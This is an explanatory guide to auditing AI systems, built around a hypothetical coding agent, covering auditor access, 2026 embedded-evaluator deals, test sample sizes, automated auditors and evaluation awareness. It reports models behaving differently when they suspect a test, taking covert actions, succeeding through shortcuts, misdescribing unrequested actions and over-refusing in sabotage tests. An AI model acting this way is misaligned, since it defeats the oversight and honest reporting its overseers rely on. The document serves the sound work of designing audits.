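Internal documents include safety cases, incident registers, results of the company's own tests and its rules for using the system. The auditor can use them to check whether Larkfield followed its own procedures. To check claim (c), that Larkfield recorded and reviewed every unpermitted action in six months of internal use, the auditor needs both the incident register and the servers' command logs.

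Auditors can learn from interviews which documents to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". For example, an engineer might mention that the team switched the monitor off for two days in June, and the auditor can then check the logs for those days. Interviews alone establish little, especially if staff are afraid to talk.

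OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, one of whom had been METR's technical contact during an investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press's October 2026 report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. An auditor who interviews staff after such firings should expect more guarded answers, whatever the reason for the firings.

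The deepest level of access lets the auditor watch the company's internal use of Tiller as it happens. The auditor sees the permissions engineers have actually given Tiller, the monitor's alerts as they arrive, and the jobs left running over a weekend. Without this access, the auditor can check claim (c) only against whatever records survive.

These forms of access support different claims, and deeper access does not necessarily include the other forms. An auditor with Tiller's complete weights but no logs would learn nothing about claim (c), even after a year of studying the model. With every log but no activations, an auditor could give a firm opinion on claim (c) but not on hidden objectives. It makes more sense to negotiate the access each claim requires than to ask for "white-box access" and hope that it covers everything.

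### The case against relying on black-box access

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the best-known argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). As Hurel and colleagues summarise it, an auditor with black-box access can try only a limited number of inputs, and the auditor's assumptions shape which ones it tries. Explanations based only on inputs and outputs may also get the causes wrong. An auditor might notice that Tiller deletes more files when a bug report is marked "urgent" and conclude that the word is the cause. The real cause could be that urgent reports come with longer error logs. The auditor could test this by varying the word and the log length separately, but only if it had thought of log length as a possible cause.

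Casper and colleagues called for white-box access and for "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built the system, such as its training process and safety filters. When they wrote, the main difficulty was that no auditor can try every input. Since then, auditors have also had reason to distrust the answers they get, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

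*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, restates the case on that ground. The paper cites an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on the o3 model. The researchers edited the model's reasoning, which an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot do, and measured how often the model took covert actions. Removing the passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

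Apollo Research argues that evaluators need more than a model's raw reasoning, because a model can detect that it is being tested without writing so. When Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, it found unwritten evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. Apollo recommends that evaluators get, at minimum, the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning access, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a developer has its own technique for suppressing evaluation awareness during tests, Apollo says outside evaluators should be able to use an equivalent. More generally, it wants them to have whatever access the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

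Editing a model's reasoning might disturb its behaviour for unrelated reasons, but the two edits to o3 moved the rate in opposite directions, as Apollo's explanation predicts. The result shows that a black-box test can seriously understate bad behaviour, but not how reliably white-box methods correct the error. The 6.5% figure also depends on tools for interpreting activations, which have errors of their own. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. The parity rule is its strongest proposal, because a developer that used activations to reach its own safety conclusion can hardly claim that an outsider could check the conclusion without them.

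Black-box access remains good enough to prove that a fault exists, and no inspection of the weights can overturn such a proof.

By September the debate had shifted from access to the model to access to the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises testing only the final checkpoint shortly before release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while a company uses the model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo cites the incident involving OpenAI's autonomous systems and Hugging Face, which began too early in development for a test of the final checkpoint to catch. Deeper access to the finished model would not have helped, because evaluators would have needed to be inside the company at the time.

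### What access costs the company

Whenever a developer extends access, it gives someone else a chance to lose, copy or misuse what it has built. Hurel and colleagues sort the risks into seven categories: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists after it should have ended. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI developers, and Google supported the project. Their severity ratings are therefore informed judgements rather than counts of past incidents, and some of those judgements came from people with an interest in protecting secrets.

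There is some evidence that attackers target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in August that it had been attacked twice. In March, attackers stole a key to an API for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had mistakenly left exposed. After investigating with its security consultants, METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

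Neither attack needed special knowledge of AI. A stolen key and an exposed connection are ordinary failures that could happen to any small organisation. The damage depends on what the key gives access to. If the key had given access to an unreleased model without safeguards, the thief would have had something much more dangerous than free computing time.

Trade secrets are a separate problem, because even an honest auditor with perfect security learns things that a competitor would pay for. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of the information is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing and training, and some could help malicious actors. Anthropic's answer is to show the information to evaluators and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

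Most of the remedies let the auditor use the company's material without possessing it. The simplest is for the auditor to work in the company's offices on its machines, so that weights and logs never leave. A more elaborate one is a secure enclave, a protected region of a processor that other software on the machine cannot read. In principle, an auditor could run secret tests on secret weights inside an enclave without either side seeing what the other had supplied. Apollo Research expects that sensitive work could be done in some kind of isolated environment, but says researchers still have to work out the technical details.

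Staged access limits how much is exposed at any one time. The auditor starts with a few models and records, and gets more once it has shown why it needs them and that it can protect them. Hurel and colleagues similarly recommend familiar security principles, such as giving each person only the access the task requires and ending it on a fixed date.

These measures protect the company better than they protect the audit. If Tiller's auditor works on Larkfield's laptops, Larkfield may be able to read the auditor's test tasks and draft findings. Staged access also lets Larkfield decide at each stage whether the auditor may continue, so it could refuse further access just after an awkward discovery. An auditor can accept both measures if the contract forbids Larkfield to look at the auditor's working files and sets the conditions for each stage in advance.

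### The embedded arrangements of 2026

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works temporarily inside a developer's offices and systems. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit such assessors, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by promising "employee-like access". Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. On 16 November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models.

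| Arrangement | Subject | Materials |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research | Internal tools and systems, the private version of the August risk report, other non-public data |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, records of training interventions, monitoring systems, some researchers |
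| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and evaluation, and monitoring records, all from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception | A handful of models, at least one of them internal only; raw chains of thought; selected evaluations; many transcripts; safety case documents |
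| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, which Goodfire analyses with its own software |

**Duration and staff.** Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, with a more complete assessment intended for early 2027, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR also has six people at Anthropic, with company equipment and workspace. On the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed, six weeks is long enough only for the lowest level of assurance.

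METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes it as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. OpenAI gives each assessor what its assignment requires. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and Von Arx told NPR that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, wrote on X that the company is giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. This is compatible with the limits Transluce and Von Arx describe, since access can be deep without being broad.

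METR has more freedom in its assignment at OpenAI than the table suggests. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR sets its own priorities for the training run and decides how to follow up on its findings. There is only a preliminary agreement for a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may be valuable, but it is not an audit, because its main reader is the company being examined.

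Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is reasonable for people who will read unreleased models' reasoning, but a company could also use a loosely worded right of approval to keep out its best-informed critics.

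Companies' control over what evaluators publish has loosened unevenly during the year. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October under terms that predated the embedded arrangement, but it removed nothing. 春夏冬 reported that Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis under the embedded arrangement. Anthropic can still redact non-public information, and METR can disclose that it did so and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic has already heavily redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The review that Anthropic left intact drew only on the company's internal risk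 report, so the two cases suggest that evaluators with more access may have to omit more from what they publish.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce has a similar right, but it faces a further restriction. It cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders otherwise know least about. Transluce's complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside the company's management will see them.

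**Employee statements.** Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report. But when Apollo requests attestation, OpenAI learns what somebody said, and in a small team that may be enough to identify the speaker. Apollo may talk freely only to employees on a pre-approved list. NPR reports that if anyone else makes contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

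Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides. Disagreements go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee, though Transluce may also approach the committee directly. None of them is independent of OpenAI as a court or an outside arbitrator would be. Transluce's strongest protection is probably publicity, because it will report every request it made, whether OpenAI approved it, and how the answer affected its conclusions.

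### The dispute over Apollo's access

Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disputing what they had agreed to. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said he was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" while discussions continued. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported both statements on 5 December. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told the news site Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

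Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Nightingale was not neutral, since its founder had criticised the programme in November. Apollo had reservations from the start, and had said earlier that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

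Chen's reply does not specify how much access OpenAI intended to give, though the word "initial" suggests that it meant to add more. But Apollo has to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that reasoning behind it would be detectable. Access to one part of one model's training could provide evidence on the first claim, but only for that part. It could not settle the third, which requires records of how OpenAI's staff use its models. If Meinke has described the offer correctly, Nightingale's conclusion follows, whatever its motives.

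The published wording helps explain how the two sides could disagree. OpenAI had offered "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data, without saying who would make the selection or judge relevance. A company could meet those terms by giving a great deal of access or very little.

### AEF-1 and the reporting of operating conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to make such differences visible with AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators should operate. The standard does not cover how to test a model. Transluce will use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions at OpenAI. It has already disclosed information that readers need, including details about access, payment, redaction and the handling of disagreements.

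A common standard makes reports easier to compare. If Transluce and another evaluator both find nothing wrong, but only one could request records beyond a fixed selection, that evaluator's result deserves more weight. AEF-1 helps less when an evaluator has poor access, because documenting a restriction warns readers about it but doesn't supply the missing evidence. Conditions that are adequate for evaluating outputs may be far too limited to support a claim like (c). OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it hopes to help establish best practices, and AEF-1 offers a starting point for that work.

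### What the auditor of Tiller needs in writing

Larkfield's auditor should not start until both sides have signed an agreement that contains the following terms:

- **Versions.** The agreement identifies the exact weights, harness and system prompt that the auditor will examine, and Larkfield confirms that customers receive the same ones.
- **Model access.** The auditor gets the public API, an API with the command filter off, raw and editable chains of thought, fine-tuning for the ten test models, and the ability to read and alter activations. Each item has a start date.
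- **Training records.** Larkfield lists every training stage and provides the tasks, grading software, scores and checkpoints for all of them. The auditor chooses any samples.
- **Company records.** The auditor itself retrieves the command logs, permission settings and incident register for 1 April to 30 September 2026. It may also watch current internal use.
- **Staff.** The auditor may speak to any employee without a manager present and need not name its sources. Larkfield promises in writing not to punish anyone for taking part.
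- **Planted incidents.** Named senior managers consent to secret test actions on Larkfield's systems, with limits on what the auditor may touch, and do not tell the engineers who keep the incident register.
- **People and time.** The agreement fixes the size of the team and the dates of the work. Larkfield may reject a team member only for a stated security risk or conflict of interest.
- **Security.** Sensitive work stays on machines at Larkfield, which may log access but may not read the auditor's test tasks or notes. Each side reports a breach to the other within a day, and all access ends on a fixed date.
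- **Publication.** Larkfield has no veto. It may redact only listed kinds of information, such as customers' data and security details, within a set number of days. The auditor may mark every redaction and say whether a conclusion depends on it, and Larkfield's board receives the full text.
- **Refusals.** The auditor keeps a list of everything it asked for and what Larkfield answered, and publishes it with the opinion.
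- **Disputes.** An outside arbitrator whom both sides have chosen in advance settles disagreements about scope within two weeks. If Larkfield does not comply, the auditor may stop work, keep its fee and publish the reason.

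## Testing what the system does with given inputs

With the agreement signed, the auditor can run tasks to test claim (a), that Tiller alters or deletes files without permission in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. The value of a clean result depends mainly on where the tasks came from and whether Tiller could detect that they were tests.

### From the claim to a set of tests

The auditor first defines the population, the full set of inputs the claim covers. For claim (a), this is every bug report customers send to the named version of Tiller. Public collections of coding problems are a different population, because their repositories are tidy and contain few files whose loss would matter to anyone.

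The best source of tests is therefore Larkfield's own recent traffic. The auditor picks bug reports at random from the last three months and restores each customer's code as it stood when the report arrived. It records what it had to leave out, such as reports from customers who don't let Larkfield reuse their data. The auditor has to build its own tests for dangerous situations that hardly ever occur in traffic, such as documentation that tells coding agents to publish passwords. These tests can expose faults, but they don't count towards the failure rate.

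The auditor then chooses the harness. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) bases this choice on the kind of claim being tested. To compare two systems, an evaluator keeps the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both. To measure the most a system can do, the evaluator uses the strongest setup a capable user would reasonably build. To test a safeguard, the evaluator uses the strongest credible attack. Claim (a) is about ordinary use, so its main test needs the standard harness with customers' usual settings.

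Testing whether Tiller could get round the command filter if someone pushed it to is a separate task. It requires capability elicitation, which means drawing out what a model is able to do. A half-hearted attempt would prove little. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the budget in a test of hacking ability from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI cites this result and recommends that evaluators who stop while performance is still rising describe their score as a lower bound.

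Elicitation can also overstate ability. If an evaluator tries fifty prompts on the same tasks and reports the best score, part of that score is luck. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, recommends three separate sets of tasks. The evaluator explores with two to five tasks, tunes prompts and settings on 70–80% of the tasks, and keeps the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final run. These percentages are a rule of thumb, but for claim (a) a formula gives the size of the final set.

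The last step is scoring. A program can list every file that Tiller changed and check the list against the customer's permission settings, but it can't decide whether "clean up the old tests" allowed Tiller to delete a folder. When there are thousands of runs, evaluators usually give such decisions to another language model, called a judge. The International Network recommends comparing the judge's decisions with human decisions on a representative sample.

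That check is too weak for a rare fault. If people reread 500 random runs and the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, they will probably see no violations, so they can estimate how often the judge raises false alarms but not how often it misses a real violation. The auditor should therefore add runs that contain known violations. If the judge misses one in five of them, the auditor needs about 37,400 clean tasks instead of about 30,000 to reach the same confidence.

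People should read the successful runs too. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, METR's reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose Tiller's true failure rate is p. The chance that one randomly drawn task goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent tasks all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is also the auditor's detection risk, since it is the chance of seeing nothing wrong when the rate is as high as p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to the detection risk that the auditor will accept, and taking logarithms of both sides, gives the number of clean tests:

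n = ln(detection risk) / ln(1 − p)

For claim (a), p is 1/10,000. At a detection risk of 10%, n is −2.302585 ÷ −0.000100005, or 23,025 after rounding up.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests at 10% detection risk | Clean tests at 5% detection risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 230,258 | 299,572 |

If a system fails at a small rate p, an auditor needs about 3/p independent tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Readers can use this to check quickly whether a report that claims a very low failure rate ran enough tests to support it.

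The auditor may accept the looser 10% only if other controls would catch some of the failures that its tests miss. The command filter can't be one of those controls, because it runs in every test and the measured rate already includes its effect.

A good system can easily fail a plan that allows no failures. If Tiller's true failure rate is 1 in 50,000, a fifth of the claimed rate, it still has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 29,956 tasks. One failure therefore means that this sample can't support claim (a) at the planned confidence, not that the claim is false.

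An auditor who wants to allow one failure at the same 5% risk needs about 47,400 tasks, and has to decide this before testing starts. If the auditor planned for 29,956 tasks with no failures, saw one failure and only then extended the sample to 47,400, the true detection risk would be about 7.6%, because Tiller would have had two chances to pass.

### When the formula does not apply

The formula assumes that the tests are independent draws from real use, but failures often come in clusters. Suppose the auditor takes 100 tasks from each of 300 customers, and Tiller fails on every task from customers who use an unusual build tool and on no others. The 30,000 tasks then amount to only 300 independent observations, one per customer. If Tiller passes them all, the auditor can rule out only that more than about 1% of customers have the problem. Running the same bug report 100 times similarly gives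 fewer than 100 independent observations. The auditor can limit clustering by taking one task from each customer, but it then has to give more weight to customers who send many tasks, because the claim is about tasks.

Real use also changes over time. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT across several releases. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, although changes to system prompts may explain part of this. A sample taken in July may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in November.

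A red team chooses inputs that it expects to cause trouble, so its success rate doesn't estimate how often the system misbehaves in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took the kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, and tried to predict whether each had risen or fallen. Predictions based on prompts that OpenAI had collected because they caused misbehaviour were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. For the same categories, predictions based on a random sample of ordinary traffic were right 92% of the time.

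The random sample has the opposite weakness. A low rate of password leaks in ordinary traffic does not protect against someone who looks for an input that makes Tiller leak them and then uses it repeatedly. An auditor needs both kinds of test and should report the results separately.

### What software testing supplies

Software engineers seldom rely on random inputs alone. Many of their methods start from a specification, a document that states what the program must do with each input. Tiller's harness can have a specification, but its model can't, because no document determines which of many acceptable repairs is the right one. Auditors can therefore check each of the model's outputs against a specification only for narrow rules, such as the permission settings.

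Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run. It is useful for the command filter because it reveals which rules no test has triggered. It is not meaningful for the model, because a handful of inputs can exercise most of the arithmetic without showing how the model will treat the next input. The auditor can instead list situations, such as programming languages, permission settings and contradictory instructions, and count how many its tests include. This exposes obvious gaps, but the tests can cover the whole list and still miss situations the auditor didn't think of.

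Metamorphic tests work without a specification or a known correct answer because they check only how two outcomes relate. The auditor changes an input in a way that shouldn't matter and compares the results. For example, if the auditor rearranges the paragraphs of a bug report or marks it "urgent", Tiller should not delete more files than before. Tiller's output varies from run to run, so the auditor has to compare failure rates over many runs of each version of the report.

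A regression suite replays old failures on every new version. For an AI model, each failure needs repeated replays, because a single replay has a 97% chance of missing a fault that occurs in 3% of runs. By the same formula as before, the auditor needs 99 clean replays to bring the risk of missing it below 5%. The tests may also enter the next model's training data, and that model may then learn to pass the tests without losing the fault. Anthropic gives this contamination as one reason for developing Bloom, a tool that generates fresh evaluations. An auditor should keep part of its suite secret and reword the rest.

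Fault seeding, the method that carries over best, means planting known faults and counting how many the tests catch. The auditor could disable one rule in the filter, or fine-tune copies of Tiller to delete log files after a failed build, and hand them to testers who don't know which copies are faulty. If the tests catch 18 of 20 faults, the estimated catch rate is 90%, though with only 20 planted faults the true rate could be as low as 72%. Seeding works without a specification for the model, because whoever plants the fault knows what it is. Planted faults are often cruder than natural ones, so the estimate is probably too high.

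### Automated behavioural auditors

People have time to write and read perhaps a few hundred test conversations during an audit, so developers and government institutes use language models to run more tests. The best-known tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025.

Petri uses three models. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to try, such as a debugging task with a test that can't be passed honestly. The auditor model turns the seed into a scenario for the target, the model being examined. It writes the system prompt, plays the user and makes up the results of any commands the target runs. If the target refuses, or remarks that it seems to be in a test, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it on traits such as deception of the user.

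For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers ran 181 seeds with each of two auditor models, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges scored every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall, while Grok 4 stood out for taking unrequested actions and then misdescribing them when questioned. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). That removes one conflict of interest, since Anthropic had been maintaining a test of its own and its competitors' products.

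Automated auditors make errors at each stage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) built on Petri to test whether four models would sabotage safety research at an AI company. The judge flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. Human reviewers checked some of these runs and found only false alarms, mostly because the target had given reasonable grounds for a less than ideal choice. The researchers could not measure how often the judge missed sabotage, because they had no confirmed cases.

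The auditor model also caused problems. It was instructed to find misalignment and sometimes distorted harmless tasks to do so. For example, it turned a project to improve a model's mathematics into one that taught the model to do pupils' homework for them, and some target models refused to help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 refused often. A model that refuses a task cannot sabotage it, so refusals shrink the sample in which sabotage could be observed.

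Rewinding makes failures harder to count. If the target misbehaves in the first branch of a conversation but not in the last, a report can describe the run as a failure or as a pass. Souly and colleagues calculated the result in the last branch, the result in any branch, and the average over all branches. An auditor should choose one of these measures in advance, because an auditor who has already seen the results will be tempted to pick the most convenient one.

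AI judges may also favour models from their own family. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the company's safety report on its September models, reports that Mythos 5.1 graded bad transcripts slightly more leniently, by 0.1 points out of 10, when told that Claude had written them.

In the same report, automated auditors ran about 4,100 investigations per model from about 2,100 seeds. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and better than Mythos 5. But even if all 4,100 investigations were clean and were random draws from real use, they would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,370. Anthropic accepts that no feasible number of investigations can characterise very rare behaviours well. Automated auditors are good at finding faults that nobody had thought to look for, but they can't establish a rate like the one in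 claim (a).

### Evaluation awareness

The calculations so far assume that Tiller behaves in a test as it would with a customer. But many current models can tell tests from real conversations. Researchers often measure this ability by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it came from a test. They report a score called AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

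In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured how well models distinguish tests from real use, and found AUROC values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found values between 0.76 and 0.89 for 12 newer models on a fresh set of transcripts, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. It also found that questions chosen to suit one model could understate another's ability by up to 0.08, and that the choice of model used to write the "real" transcripts explained 11% of the variation in scores. Claude's writing looked more like real use to every judge. Small differences between published scores are therefore weak evidence that one model detects tests better than another.

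A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Evaluators look for unprompted recognition in the model's chain of thought. Li and colleagues recount that in Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model showed such recognition, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator has since declined to give any alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often.

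Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's awareness in real ChatGPT traffic with its awareness in conventional evaluations:

| Measure | Real traffic | Conventional evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the model, when asked, calls the transcript a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The reasoning considers how someone will oversee or grade the work | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

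The second copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer as "solution.py".

A model that doesn't mention being tested in its chain of thought may still be aware of the test. Heidari and colleagues found that the activations of each of six models with public weights distinguished tests from ordinary conversations. Yet for every model, a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of the written answers, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test. Anthropic's 6.5% figure for Claude Mythos Preview is a share of single turns, and a conversation has many turns. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on that model, says that about 29% of whole transcripts showed internal signs of awareness.

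Measuring awareness case by case is even harder. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model afterwards doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while working.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to an auditor only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. In Apollo's experiment on o3, removing thoughts about being tested nearly doubled the rate of covert actions. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that written awareness has a limited effect on what models do, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and acting differently in it. Apollo also gave GPT-5.5 a test in which high scores were supposed to bring unwelcome consequences for the model. OpenAI reports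 that the model showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness in 52% of the samples but still answered correctly.

The reassuring results don't offset the others, because the results come from different models and different temptations, and most of the reassuring ones rely on awareness that the model put into words. An auditor can't know in advance which pattern a new model will follow, so the auditor should calculate how informative the audit's result would be if the model followed the bad one.

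### What recognition does to the numbers

Suppose Tiller recognises 90% of the auditor's tests and behaves perfectly in those, while it never mistakes a customer's task for a test. Only the other 10% of tests show how it treats customers. If its failure rate with customers is p, the rate in the tests is 0.1 × p. A measured bound of 1 in 10,000 then supports only

p < (1/10,000) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1/1,000

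The auditor would need about 300,000 clean tests to support the original claim. If Tiller recognised 98.9% of tests, as GPT-5.2's second copy did when asked, the same measured bound would support only a claim of 1 in 110. If it recognised all of them, no number of tests would support the claim.

Two things can make this result less severe. First, recognising a test may make bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it. If Tiller's failure rate rose by the same factor as o3's rate of covert actions did when researchers removed o3's thoughts about testing, a measured rate of 1 in 10,000 would become about 1 in 5,500. Second, models sometimes mistake real tasks for tests. If Tiller suspected a test as often with customers as with the auditor, and reacted the same way, its measured rate would need no correction. The auditor therefore aims to make suspicion as common in its tests as in real use,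 which may not require removing it altogether.

### Tests rebuilt from real traffic

The most direct remedy is to build the tests from real use. Williams and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, kept everything up to one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted misbehaviour in these replies to forecast its rate after release. The rebuilt conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic on all three measures of awareness in the table.

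Their forecasts were useful but not precise enough for a claim like (a). Across 60 comparisons, the forecast and actual rates were strongly correlated, but for GPT-5.4 the method did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. The method's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. If the threshold had been 1 in 10,000, or 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed in simulation even though its actual rate was 3.5 times the threshold. The researchers traced most of their large errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, and they have since fixed some of these differences.

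Agents like Tiller are harder to simulate, because each command depends on files and services that may have changed since the original session. Letting an untested model act on the live files and services would risk causing the harm that the auditor is looking for. In a second experiment, which used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had another model make up the results of commands. Without extra help, the model produced simulations that passed for real in 11.6% of comparisons. When it had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past commands and read-only access to network services, its simulations passed in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A single model judged these comparisons, and a more capable one might notice more differences.

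Rebuilt traffic also contains only situations that users have already created. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. Outsiders without access to private logs can use public conversations instead, but in OpenAI's tests this raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Tiller's auditor avoids this loss of accuracy because its agreement lets it use Larkfield's records.

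For dangerous situations that traffic doesn't contain, auditors have to make invented scenarios more convincing. Anthropic added a filter that makes Petri's auditor model rewrite implausible messages, and also revised the seeds. Together, these changes cut Claude models' awareness of being tested by a median of 47%, counting only awareness that the models expressed. The changes also made opportunities to misbehave harder to notice, and some targets overlooked them, so a lower rate of bad behaviour could partly reflect these missed opportunities.

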